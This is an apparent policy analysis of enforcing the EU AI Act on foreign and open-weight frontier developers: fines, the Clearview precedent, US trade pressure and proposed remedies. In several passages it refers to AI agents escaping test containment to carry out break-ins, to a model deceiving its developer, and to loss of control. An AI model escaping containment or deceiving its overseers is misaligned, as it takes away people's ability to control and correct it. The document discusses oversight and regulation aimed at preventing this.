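Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported revenue of about $403 billion for 2025. Its maximum fine in 2026 would be about $12 billion, or roughly €10.5 billion at July's exchange rate. The calculation is harder for private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose published figures are often unaudited run rates, meaning a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. A developer with revenue of €1 billion in December could announce a run rate of €12 billion even if its revenue for the whole year was only €7 billion.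 Its maximum fine would be €210 million, based on the year's actual revenue, rather than the €360 million implied by the run rate.

The size of a fine also depends on whose turnover counts. The law firm Freshfields reads Article 101 as referring to the whole corporate group. But Article 101 mentions only the turnover of "providers", whereas Article 99 uses "undertaking", a term that in competition law can cover a parent and its subsidiaries. A subsidiary that builds models but sells little could argue that only its own sales count. The Commission would probably resist, because a group could otherwise shrink its fines by moving its models into a company with no revenue.

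Actual fines are likely to be much lower than the ceiling. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the company made under the Code. In July 2026, it fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, the Union's competition law for large platforms. That was about 0.25% of Alphabet's 2025 revenue, while the law allows up to 10%.

Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments", which grow as long as a company disobeys, but it sets no rate for them and does not list them among the penalties the Commission may impose. A developer that defied an order could reasonably argue that it owed a single fine rather than a daily charge.

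### What the Commission can reach

Under Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a Commission fine is enforceable in every member state. A national authority checks only that the decision is genuine, and the Commission can then collect the money through the same procedures as any other creditor. If Larch refused to pay, the Commission could use those procedures to collect from Larch's bank account in Frankfurt or from the fees owed by its customer in Lisbon.

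A European subsidiary's property is harder to seize, because the subsidiary is a separate company and Article 101 allows fines only on providers. But the Commission could try to seize the shares in the subsidiary, because the parent owns them.

For most developers, losing the EU market would cost more than the fine. Suppose a developer has a worldwide turnover of €2 billion a year, €400 million of it from the Union. The largest possible fine is 3% of turnover, or €60 million, while leaving the Union would cost it €400 million in sales every year. The maximum fine exceeds a year's EU sales only if those sales are less than 3% of turnover, or less than €15 million for a company with a turnover below €500 million.

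The headline of Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, refers to the Commission's power to keep a model off the market. The Commission can use this power only through the provider, which risks a fine if it refuses to withdraw its model. The power does not let the Commission order internet companies to block the model. Under the Union's market surveillance law, authorities can require that access to a website be restricted when a product poses a serious risk and nothing else would work. That law applies to AI systems, so the Commission would have a better chance of blocking a dangerous chatbot than the model behind it.

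Closing the market would also hurt Europeans. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* points out that the Act will mostly police foreign companies, and that Europe has no industry-leading alternative to their models. A withdrawal order against OpenAI would cut off every European firm that had built a product on its models. The Commission can threaten withdrawal more credibly when a developer's customers could easily switch to another.

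The authorised representative gives the Commission an address in the Union where it can send letters and decisions. That can save months, as the Clearview case shows, but Article 54 does not make the representative pay the developer's fines. Failing to appoint a representative is an infringement, but it leads only to another fine, which may be equally hard to collect.

Business customers add some commercial pressure. A bank in Milan that builds on a model needs documentation from the model's provider, and the bank's lawyers may not want to depend on a supplier that is defying the Commission. However, the rules for models do not penalise a customer merely for its supplier's violations.

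### The Clearview fines

Clearview collects photos of faces from the internet and sells police forces a search engine for identifying people. It claims to have more than 60 billion photos. According to noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, four data protection authorities in the Union have fined Clearview, and a fifth, in Austria, found its conduct unlawful but did not fine it.

Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), a joint investigation with Italy's IrpiMedia, found that Clearview had paid none of these fines. IAPP's *CNIL orders additional 5.2M euro fine against Clearview AI* describes the extra French penalty below, and Biometric Update describes the Dutch penalty.

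| Authority | Penalty | Last reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | €20 million (2022) | Unpaid |
| Greece | €20 million (2022) | Unpaid |
| France | €20 million (2022), plus €5.2 million for not showing that it had complied | Unpaid |
| Netherlands | €30.5 million (2024), plus just over €5 million if violations continued | Unpaid |
| United Kingdom | About £7.5 million (2022) | Before the Court of Appeal in October 2026 |

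The fixed penalties in the Union come to €95.7 million. The additional Dutch penalty would bring the total to about €100 million, the figure noyb gives.

Clearview appears to have no office or assets in the Union, and no treaty requires American courts to enforce these fines. Many countries treat such fines as matters of foreign public law and do not recognise them, according to a 2021 study for the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. Greece's tax authority would normally collect the Greek fine, but it cannot because Clearview has no economic activity in Greece.

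Even delivering the papers to Clearview AI was difficult. The Greek consulate in New York tried to serve the decision, but nobody from the company came to receive it. Italy's regulator asked the US Federal Trade Commission to help notify Clearview, according to Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* (2025). Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří*, on the Czech site Lupa.cz, reports that Clearview still has no representative in the Union.

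Regulators and campaigners have looked for other ways to put pressure on Clearview. The Dutch authority warned organisations in the Netherlands that they could face penalties for using its services, and has considered holding its directors personally liable. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers, who could be arrested if they travelled to Europe. These methods would be hard to use under the AI Act's rules for models, which penalise providers but not their managers or customers.

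Clearview has contested its fine in court only in the United Kingdom. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the British regulator lacked jurisdiction, and a higher tribunal partly reversed that decision in October 2025. According to *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026), the Court of Appeal began a three-day hearing on 19 October 2026. The questions before the court include whether Clearview itself monitors people's behaviour in Britain and whether its work for foreign police forces puts it outside British data protection law. The ruling may clarify how far that law reaches, but it will not give the regulator a new way to collect the fine in New York.

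Most frontier developers are in a different position from Clearview, which says it has no customers in the Union. Data protection law can apply to Clearview anyway because that law also covers companies that monitor people there. The AI Act's rules for models apply only when a model is supplied to the Union market, and a developer that sells access there could lose customers. A developer that gives its model away is more like Clearview.

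### Open weights with no European office

Rowan, a hypothetical laboratory in Singapore, uploads the weights of a model with systemic risk to a public repository. It lets anyone use them and hopes to sell technical support to companies in Asia. The upload very probably places the model on the Union market, and Rowan cannot use the open-source exemption from appointing a representative. Rowan does not appoint one, assess the model's risks or reply to letters.

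The Commission could fine Rowan up to €15 million, or possibly more. It would then need a court in Singapore to enforce the fine, and that court might refuse, as in the United States. If Rowan never visits, banks or sells in Europe, the fine would matter mainly as a warning to European companies and as a debt Rowan would face if it later entered the market.

A request to withdraw the model would have some effect if Rowan cooperated by deleting the files and asking the repository to remove copies. If Rowan refused, the Commission could approach the repository directly. Under the Digital Services Act, a hosting company can lose its protection from liability if it knows it is storing illegal content and does nothing. That law defines illegal content broadly enough for the Commission to argue that the files qualify. The repository could answer that Rowan's failure to assess the model's risks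 does not make the weights themselves illegal. Either way, a large repository with European customers might prefer to remove the files.

Removal stops new downloads from that site but doesn't affect copies on private computers, file-sharing networks or other repositories. Rowan has no technical means of disabling those copies. People will also have made altered versions under new names, some with the safeguards trained out. A recall notice would reach law-abiding users first, because they read such notices, and an attacker who wanted the model for hacking could keep it.

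A recall would work better for very large models, because most people who want to use one need a company to run it for them. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Moonshot unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at four bits per parameter, its weights would fill 1.4 terabytes, far more than the memory of an ordinary computer. The Commission could put pressure on European cloud companies that host such models, though its powers over models are aimed at providers rather than hosts. Customers could also turn to a host outside the Union.

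For open weights, the useful time to act is before release, when the Commission has no veto. It could in theory order an urgent interim ban, but that would work only if it knew about the model in time and Rowan obeyed.

### Comply everywhere, only in Europe, or stay out?

A foreign developer that takes the Act seriously can adopt European requirements for all its business, meet them only for what it sells in Europe, or keep its model out of the Union.

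Following the EU's rules worldwide is often the cheapest option for work that a company does once per model. A company that tests whether its model can help make a biological weapon has no reason to repeat the test for each country. It also cannot easily respect European copyright opt-outs in only one version of the model, because removing the works would mean training a second model. It needs to protect the model's weights wherever it stores them, because a thief can steal them from a server in Texas and use them in Paris.

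Other duties are easy to confine to Europe. A company can send its model report only to the AI Office, apply a stricter filter to European users, or launch in Canada while it finishes its European paperwork. It can also stay out of the European market, as Meta and Tencent did when they excluded the Union from some of their licences. Staying out avoids the cost of compliance but gives up the revenue.

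Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, studies how companies make this choice. In 2012 she coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of European rules through companies that follow them worldwide, even though no treaty requires them to. In her account, the effect depends on a large market, a regulator able to enforce its rules, strict standards, and customers whom companies cannot serve from a place with looser rules. Following one standard everywhere must also be cheaper or easier for a company than keeping several. Bradford distinguishes this effect from a second one, in which foreign governments copy the rules into their own law.

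Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied the idea to AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), before legislators had agreed the rules for general-purpose models. They examined similar conditions, including the structure of the market, the strictness of the rules, the regulator's capacity and how readily companies and customers would leave. They also considered at what stage of development a company has to split its product into European and other versions. Splitting it before training means paying for much of the development twice, while a later split may need only a setting or an extra form. They expected parts of the Act to have a Brussels effect, especially the rules for some high-risk systems sold by large American companies.

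### What developers did in 2025 and 2026

Most leading American laboratories signed the Code, which fits the theory, since they wanted the European market and much of the work the Code calls for is on the model itself. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks for managing dangerous capabilities before the Code existed, and its drafters borrowed from that practice. A company that follows its framework in every country is therefore not necessarily doing so because of the EU.

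California's law on frontier models, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. A company in San Francisco would now need some of the documents the AI Act requires even if the European Union repealed the Act. The two laws reinforce each other, but it is hard to say how much either one affects any company's behaviour.

The evidence on releases suggests the opposite. Meta refused to sign the Code, and its licence exclusions fit Siegmann and Anderljung's point that a company can split its product late, training one model for the whole world and then deciding country by country where to offer it.

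In August 2026 the Commission was still writing to companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content. The Act's copyright rules should have been among the most influential outside the EU, because training a separate model for the EU costs much more than training one for every market. A summary posted online helps readers in every country, but a developer that delays publishing it also avoids that work everywhere.

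The AI Office's small staff also weakens the effect. Five members of the European Parliament warned in May that the office's resources did not match its task, The Next Web reports. A developer that expects slow enforcement has less reason to rebuild its worldwide procedures around the EU's rules.

So far, the Brussels effect looks plausible for testing, security and risk management, which are hard to vary by country, but weak for decisions about where to release a model. It has little influence on a developer like Rowan, for whom access to the European market has no value.

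### Pressure from Washington

The US government has repeatedly objected to European digital rules. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. In April, Bloomberg reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the European Commission to oppose the draft Code of Practice. The Commission published the final Code in July anyway.

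The trade threats have mostly concerned laws other than the AI Act. After the Commission fined Google $3.46 billion in September 2025 over its advertising business, President Donald Trump said he was prepared to open an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, according to JURIST's *EU fines Google $3.46B for antitrust violations*. Section 301 lets the United States impose tariffs in response to trade practices it finds unreasonable or discriminatory. In December the Commission fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million, and Musk called for abolishing the EU (Anadolu's *Major fines, lawsuits against Big Tech over AI and data practices*).

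The dispute escalated in July 2026, when US lawmakers urged Trump to open a trade investigation into the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, according to *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Twenty-five Republican members of Congress sent Trump a letter naming European companies that could face retaliation, including Nokia, Volkswagen and Airbus, according to Euronews' *Google fine ‘creates uncertainty’ for EU-US trade deal, US Trade Representative says* (2026).

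The EU fined Google €890 million on 23 July. The next day Trump announced an immediate Section 301 investigation and predicted "a substantial TARIFF" on the Union (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). He also said the penalties on American companies would be "entirely reversed".

European officials replied that the rules apply equally to every company doing business in the Union, Anadolu reports. They also hoped to settle the dispute through dialogue, according to Transport Topics' *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google fine*. Four months later, the US Trade Representative was still preparing to investigate the Digital Markets Act and other rules it considered unfair to American technology companies, according to three unnamed sources cited by Politico and relayed in SBS's South Korean report *트럼프 행정부, 한국·EU·호주 디지털 규제 무역법 301조 조사 검토*. Those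 rules could include the AI Act, but the SBS report does not name it.

### Has the pressure changed how the Commission enforces the AI Act?

American threats appear to have affected the Commission's digital enforcement in general. Mediafax's *UE vrea să restricționeze accesul copiilor la rețelele sociale* reports a Financial Times finding that, over 18 months, the threats had influenced the Commission's approach to cases against American companies and exposed divisions among officials. One European official told the Financial Times that the Commission avoids unnecessary provocations over technology. Anthony Whelan, the Commission's most senior competition official, denied that geopolitical pressure keeps it from opening investigations. Both may be right, since the Commission can still open cases but consider Washington's reaction when deciding their timing and the size of the fines.

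There is much less evidence that American pressure has affected the AI Act. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules after lobbying by both European and American companies, but it did not change the duties of model providers. The AI Office still sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in the months after Trump's July threat. The American export order delayed ENISA's access to Mythos 5, but it concerned the model's security risks and was not retaliation for European enforcement.

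Some people still fear that the United States will impose tariffs in response to the AI Act. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi that Washington might treat enforcement of the Act as an attack on American commercial interests, as it had with the Digital Markets Act. His concern is reasonable, because the largest AI developers include companies that Trump has already defended by name. But the American threats over the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act followed fines, and by early December 2026 the Commission had not fined anyone under the AI Act's rules for models.

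## How could the gaps be closed?

Even if the Commission used all its powers, it could do little about a model that a developer uses only in California or sells everywhere except Europe. It cannot make developers share the flaws their models find, and it may never collect a fine from a company with no assets in the Union.

Proposals to close these gaps range from reading the Act's current text more broadly to negotiating a treaty. Some people think Europe needs better enforcement rather than new law, and others want the Act to require less.

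### The case against new legislation

In its June commentary, CEPS argues that "the legal text mostly already covers this". The Act applies to foreign developers on the Union market and to open-source models with systemic risk, so CEPS thinks Europe mainly lacks the means to enforce it. CEPS wants an AI Office that can test a model's hacking ability itself instead of relying on the developer's word.

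In early September, the Trump administration used a G20 meeting on innovation in North Carolina to urge other countries to avoid Europe's approach. Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen defended the Act by replying that the two sides often end up addressing the same safety concerns. Her reply supports the Act's choice of safeguards, but it does not help the Commission get information from a developer that the Act does not cover.

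There is a good practical argument for waiting to amend the Act, since legislators who changed it now might fix the wrong part. By early December, the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months and was still asking which models had caused the summer's break-ins. If those models share a pre-training run with models on sale in Europe, the Commission's guidelines already bring them under the Act.

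CEPS focuses mostly on models that anyone can download. More testing staff would not give the Commission power over a model like Hazel, which Tamarack uses only in San Francisco, and would not require anyone to report a flaw.

CEPS also wants duties for the sites that distribute models, such as GitHub and Hugging Face. Despite CEPS's main argument, these duties would probably need new legislation, because the Act places its duties for models on providers, not hosts. Legislators could, for example, require large sites to check that the provider of a model with systemic risk has a representative in the Union before letting Europeans download the model. Rowan, the Singapore laboratory that ignores the Commission's letters, would then lose its easiest route to European users.

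Most companies get open models from a few well-known sites, and the Commission can collect a fine from a site with European customers. People can still share the files through torrents and smaller sites, as CEPS acknowledges.

CEPS concludes that requiring an authorised representative achieves little. Its main example is Italy's ban on the app of the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025, which took 72 hours but left the model's weights available to download. But Italy acted under data protection law, six months before the AI Act required anyone to appoint a representative. The case therefore shows that banning an app does not remove the weights, but it cannot show how well the AI Act's requirement works.

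### Revised guidelines or a court ruling

Pistillo and Andrš already read the Act as covering much internal use. The Commission may be moving in the same direction. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, cites a Euractiv report that internal models might soon fall under the EU's safety rules.

The Commission could adopt this reading by revising its guidelines, which needs no vote in the Parliament or the Council. It could state there that a company puts an agent into service in the Union when a permanent team there uses it, and that the model inside then counts as being on the market. It could also state that a model is no longer under development once employees rely on it for their daily work. If Tamarack gave Hazel to its engineers in Dublin, it would then know that the Commission expected a full risk assessment.

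Revised guidelines would do much less about Hazel's use in San Francisco, because they cannot remove the Act's requirement of a link to the Union. They also could not count an escape as a sale. They could, however, explain what a provider must do to contain tests of a model already on the market. The Commission's strongest argument about the break-ins is based on that duty.

A developer would object that the Commission was trying to change the law without the legislators, and the Court of Justice might agree. Even so, clear guidance would make it harder for a developer to claim that a later fine came as a surprise. Some companies would also comply rather than spend years in court.

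A ruling from the Court of Justice would settle the matter, but the Commission cannot simply ask for one. The Court could rule if the Commission fined a developer and the developer challenged the decision, or if a national court referred the question. For example, if agents escaped from a test and damaged a company in Lille, the company might sue the developer in France. If the case depended on whether the AI Act required the developer to contain the agents, the French judge could ask the Court of Justice. The Court takes about a year and a half on average to answer a national court's question.

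The Commission might lose a court case over whether the Act covers a developer's internal models. A developer that is unsure whether it does has some reason to answer questions about those models, and a narrow ruling would remove that reason.

### A stricter Code of Practice

The AI Office can revise the Code faster than legislators can amend the Act. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) proposes that the next revision include a public list of the points at which developers make judgements that science alone cannot settle. Developers would have to state what they decided at each point and why, but they could still decide as they liked.

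One of her examples comes from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task, OpenAI assumed the model could have done it and counted the refusal as a success. A model that completes 40 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and refuses 30 would score 70% by OpenAI's method and 40% if refusals counted as failures. OpenAI's choice is the cautious one, and the company disclosed it, but the Code does not require companies to present such choices in a way that lets the AI Office compare them.

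This would help the Office understand the reports it already receives, but a revised Code would have to go further to close the gaps. It could set standards for isolating models during hacking tests, require reports of near misses, ask signatories to report on their most capable internal models, and include a promise to warn software makers about serious flaws.

The Commission can also make the Code more precise without reopening it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is a legal analysis of the commitment on who inside a company must manage systemic risk. It explains how companies should divide four responsibilities for risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and includes a detailed checklist. After a break-out, a clear division would help the Commission find out who had approved the test environment.

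Companies sign the Code voluntarily, so stricter terms could lead some to leave. They would gain little by leaving if the Commission still judged them against the Code, but that pressure works only for models the Act covers. A signatory that broke a promise about an internal model outside the Act would damage its reputation but would not owe a fine.

### Duties that begin with training or internal use

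Hungary has made the most ambitious proposal of any member state. In October, its government circulated an informal paper calling for a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) made up of EU experts. According to 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026), the team could join a company's work during development and testing, assess the risks, and slow or stop a model it considered dangerous. Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's technology minister, says companies' voluntary promises are not enough.

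The paper also proposes that governments vet and security-clear evaluators in advance, and that there be national contact points in case a provider loses control of a model, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. These measures are more modest and could probably begin without amending the Act.

FAST would go well beyond the present law, which gives the Commission no general power to veto even the release of a model. It would cover the period before release, when the Commission has the least power. But EU officials have no authority to enter a laboratory in San Francisco. They could work there only with the developer's consent, under an agreement with the United States, or if legislators made access a condition of selling in Europe.

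In the Huxiu commentary, Zhang Ying suggests a new legal category of "quasi-provider" for companies still training or testing a model. These companies would have to monitor the model's written reasoning, isolate test environments behind two layers of network protection, and report cyber incidents. The proposal suits the summer's break-ins better than a rule that applies only after an agent has escaped, because developers would have to build the containment beforehand.

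Hacker and colleagues would instead broaden the Act's idea of systemic risk. They would judge a risk by how large the harm is, whether it damages society beyond the sum of individual losses, whether it is irreversible, and how easily it spreads through connected systems. Their framework also covers failures that arise when many agents or models interact, which is relevant to an attack by hundreds of agents. It would change what providers have to assess but would not affect which companies count as providers.

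Any amendment needs a proposal from the Commission, a majority in the Parliament and a qualified majority of governments in the Council. The Omnibus took about eight months, but it mostly gave companies more time to comply. The original Act took more than three years.

### Can the Union legislate for models it never sees on its market?

Legislators could require every company that sells a model with systemic risk in Europe to assess all its models above the compute threshold, including those it uses only at home. Tamarack would then have to assess Hazel because it sells another model, Cedar, to Europeans.

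In 2000, the Court of Justice annulled a ban on tobacco advertising because the Union's internal-market powers do not give it a general power to regulate. A law based on Article 114 must genuinely improve how the market works, for example by removing obstacles to trade. Tamarack would argue that an engineering tool in California has nothing to do with trade between France and Germany.

Two later rulings help the Commission's side. In 2002, the Court upheld limits on tar in cigarettes made in the Union for export, partly because smugglers could bring them back and undermine the rules for cigarettes sold in the Union. Internal models can also affect the European market, by training a model sold there or by escaping. In 2011, the Court let the Union count an airline's emissions over a whole transatlantic flight if the plane took off or landed in Europe. That ruling shows that the Union can attach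 conditions to business in Europe that take account of what happens elsewhere, but it does not settle what Article 114 allows, because the emissions law rested on environmental powers.

A rule that applied to a laboratory because it sells another model in the Union would have a reasonable chance of surviving a court challenge, especially if it covered only risks that could reach Europe. A rule for a laboratory that sells nothing in the Union would be much harder to defend. Legislators could try Article 352 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows action where no other article gives the necessary powers, but every member state's government would have to agree. Even then, the Commission would have no obvious way to make the laboratory comply.

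The airline case also shows the political risk. In 2012, the US Congress authorised the government to forbid American airlines from taking part in the scheme. The Union then suspended the scheme for flights to and from other continents.

### Discoveries and damage

The Union could regulate the discovery of software flaws more easily, because the flawed software is usually on sale in Europe even when the model used to find the flaw is not. Legislators could amend the Cyber Resilience Act so that anyone who finds a serious flaw with a frontier model must tell the software's maker within a fixed time. Vliet, the Utrecht company whose software runs water pumps, would then have a right to a prompt warning.

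A broad duty to report flaws might discourage independent researchers and add to the many doubtful reports already being filed, so legislators could limit it to large developers and confirmed flaws. A laboratory in Seattle with no European business could still ignore the duty.

Liability law is another option. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that members of the European Parliament are divided over whether to bring back the AI liability rules that the Commission withdrew in 2025. A Green member who defended the rules argued that an unsafe product, such as a phone charger that explodes, is not considered innovative.

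Liability depends on harm, so it could cover an escaped model that nobody had ever sold in Europe. The Union's rules on cross-border claims usually apply the law of the country where the damage occurs. A private judgment may also be easier to collect than a fine, because many American states enforce foreign judgments for compensation but not foreign penalties. The main drawback is that victims can sue only after the damage and must prove what caused it. New rules could make causation easier to prove by requiring the developer to disclose its records.

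### Would wider duties keep models out of Europe?

Many European legislators want to reduce the burden of the Act. The Brussels Times' *EU delays AI rules amid ban on controversial nudifier tools* reports that Parliament approved the Omnibus in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Arba Kokalari, who co-led the work on it, said Parliament was "pressing the pause button on the AI Act". The Omnibus did not delay the rules for model providers, but the vote suggests that widening the Act would face strong opposition.

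The best argument against extending the Act to unreleased models is that developers could avoid the extra duties by leaving the EU market, which could increase the number of models withheld from Europe. A laboratory that earns €20 million a year in Europe might decide that the revenue did not justify the risk to its secrets if selling one model there meant letting outsiders examine every model it uses internally. Europeans would lose the product, and the Commission would lose its power to question the laboratory.

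Commentators quoted by Huxiu already predict that stricter enforcement will make many models unavailable in Europe. That seems too strong for the largest developers, which have far more to lose by leaving and already assess some internal use under California law, but more plausible for smaller laboratories and companies that release weights for free. Limiting the rule to the most capable models of companies with large sales in Europe would reduce that risk, but it would miss some of the models that worry the rule's supporters.

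### Testing by agreement

In a November letter described by Calea Europeană, Finland and Estonia asked for an independent European capacity to assess the most advanced models and for EU measures to respond to serious AI incidents. A body like UK AISI could test a model before release, wherever the developer planned to sell it, if the developer agreed.

Tests that developers consent to need no new law. If legislators wanted a separate agency, they could probably create it under Article 114, since the Court accepted in 2006 that the same power was a valid basis for ENISA.

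A joint body would also negotiate from a better position than most member states could alone. In September, Tanács told journalists that Hungary would struggle to reach high-level agreements with American developers. He said foreigners believed that Russian intelligence services had moved freely through the country's systems for 16 years (Qubit, *Tanács Zoltán*, 2026). A developer might have similar doubts about a European body that shared every result with all 27 governments, so the body would have to restrict access to its results.

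Staffing would be another difficulty. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that the Office has more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in its safety unit, where most have technical backgrounds. According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, the Office advertised salaries from about $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading developers can easily earn more than a million dollars. Low taxes on EU salaries make up little of that difference.

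Even a well-staffed institute can be refused access to a model. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before releasing it. A European institute would have one advantage over the British one, because the Commission could demand access under Article 92 if the model was on the Union market. For any other model, the institute would depend on the developer's goodwill.

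Governments could share results instead of repeating each other's tests. Article 78 already lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it. But UK AISI tests models under its own agreements with developers, so it might need their permission before passing results to the Commission.

### Evaluators inside the laboratory

In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to what he calls embedded evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) describes these evaluators as outside teams with desks, badges and company laptops. They would have nearly the same permissions as the company's own risk staff and could publish what they found.

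Constantin writes that much of what Amodei describes has been binding in Europe since August 2025. That is true of risk assessments and incident reports, but Article 55 does not require a company to embed outside evaluators. It also does not apply to models that never reach the Union market. Embedded evaluators could still see how Tamarack uses Hazel in San Francisco, or notice before a test that the environment has a live internet connection.

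The promise depends on Anthropic choosing to keep it. Anthropic announced it days after releasing Mythos 5.1 without giving UK AISI early access. Martino Lena accepts that the company may have made both decisions in good faith, but objects that safety then depends on a company's own incentives. According to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*, Hungary would make outside evaluators compulsory. That would solve the problem for any company the law could reach.

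European authorities would see what the evaluators published, but might not see their other findings. The Commission could request unpublished findings under Article 91 if they concerned a model on the Union market. It could also ask a company to accept evaluators from Europe, but it has no power to require this.

Amodei also asked the US government for an exemption from antitrust law, so that competitors could agree to slow development. Constantin points out that Amodei did not mention Europe in his post, but the Union's competition rules prohibit agreements that limit technical development and affect the European market, unless the benefits meet strict conditions. Developers would have good reason to consult the Commission about such an agreement, even if it concerned unreleased models. The Commission could ask them for safety information when it gave its view.

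### A treaty

On 1 December, ministers from several member states called for more international cooperation on AI safety. Tanács wanted the Union to promote an international agreement, and Anne Le Hénanff of France rejected the idea that AI safety concerns only other parts of the world. In November, the European Parliament had passed a non-binding resolution asking for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* gives the vote as 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions.

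A treaty could cover unreleased models, withheld models and discoveries if the United States and China joined. Laboratories in those two countries build most of these models, and an agreement among other countries would give inspectors no right to enter those laboratories.

The nuclear comparison is also imperfect because the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept international inspections, but not the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers. An AI treaty would need the closest inspections in the countries with the most advanced technology. An agreement between countries to share warnings about escaped agents or dangerous software flaws would be less ambitious but easier to negotiate, because every country would benefit.

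### What the developers' home states require

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that California's law on frontier models, SB 53, requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, and its heaviest duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Under this law, Tamarack would probably have to assess Hazel even if only its own engineers used it.

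Under California's law, the company must publish its general framework and normally send the state a summary of its internal-use assessments every three months. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has largely followed California's law since it was amended in early 2026. Illinois adopted SB 315 in July 2026. Huxiu reports that the Illinois law treats development itself as a reason for regulation and requires an annual third-party audit, which neither California nor New York does. But the California and Illinois laws still require the main public disclosures only when a company deploys a new or substantially changed model.

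California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, while New York allows 72 hours. Under California's narrow definition, a loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer counts only in certain circumstances. The break-in at Hugging Face may not have qualified. Huxiu says OpenAI published its technical report on the attack without any legal duty.

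The European Commission would see only part of this information. Anyone can read the published frameworks, but California keeps incident reports and internal-use summaries out of its public records. The law lets state officials pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but does not mention foreign authorities. The Commission could ask Tamarack for its Californian filings under Article 91, but only as far as they helped it assess Cedar.

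Depending on these laws would also leave Europe exposed to American politics. In December 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could override them. For DeepSeek or Alibaba, Europe would be depending on Chinese law. Still, a US state can enforce its rules against a company that has no assets in Europe, and a European agreement to share incident reports with California, New York and Illinois would require few resources.

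### Contracts, computers and European models

Public authorities can ask for more in a contract than the AI Act requires. A ministry buying a chatbot could require its supplier to warn it about flaws that the supplier's models find in the ministry's software. Union procurement law requires contract terms to relate to the purchase, so the ministry would find it much harder to demand information about an unrelated internal model.

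EU institutions would also have to be willing to buy from someone else. In July, *‘Parliament has not been immune to AI slop’* (Collins, 2026) described a platform that would give the European Parliament access to models from Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. Only Mistral is European. In its November resolution, the Parliament said EU institutions should prioritise European tools, but until those tools are good enough, a threat to stop buying American ones is not very convincing.

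The Union could offer computing capacity, since a developer that wanted to train or run models in a European data centre might accept testing as a condition. But a €30 billion plan for seven AI computing centres has run late. mitk.am's *ԵՄ երկրները դեռևս չեն կարողանում համաձայնության գալ արհեստական բանականության հարցում* (2026) reports that the agency in charge has postponed the application deadline twice, most recently because governments needed time to settle their budgets.

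Finland and Estonia want investment in European frontier models as a basis for the Union's influence over AI. Such models would also have a legal advantage, because a company in Paris that used its model internally would be using it in the Union, making it much easier to bring under the Act than a company in San Francisco. But a European model would provide no information about Hazel and might take years to match the American ones. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, acknowledged on 1 December that Europe still needs to catch up, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*.

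### Remedies and gaps

In the table, unreleased models are those that developers use or test internally, and withheld models are those they release elsewhere but not in Europe.

| Remedy | Unreleased models | Withheld models | Discoveries | Companies beyond collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More testing staff under the present Act | Only where linked to a covered model | No | No | No |
| Revised guidelines or a court ruling | Mainly those used by staff in the Union | Could clarify when an exclusion works | No | No |
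| Stricter Code of Practice | If signatories agree | If signatories agree | If signatories agree | No |
| Amendment covering all models of companies that sell in Europe | Yes, if the courts uphold it | Yes, for the same companies, but others may leave | No | No |
| Duty to warn software makers | No | No | Yes, for companies the Union can reach | No |
| Duties for hosting sites | No | Could limit downloads | No | Could limit downloads |
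| Liability rules | After harm | After harm | Little | Private judgments may be easier to collect |
| Testing by agreement and embedded evaluators | Yes, while the developer consents | Yes, while the developer consents | If the agreement includes them | Only with the company's cooperation |
| International treaty | If the United States and China join | If the United States and China join | If the treaty includes them | If home governments enforce it |
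| American state laws | Yes, for large developers, but Brussels sees little | Yes, for large developers, but Brussels sees little | No | Home state can impose penalties |
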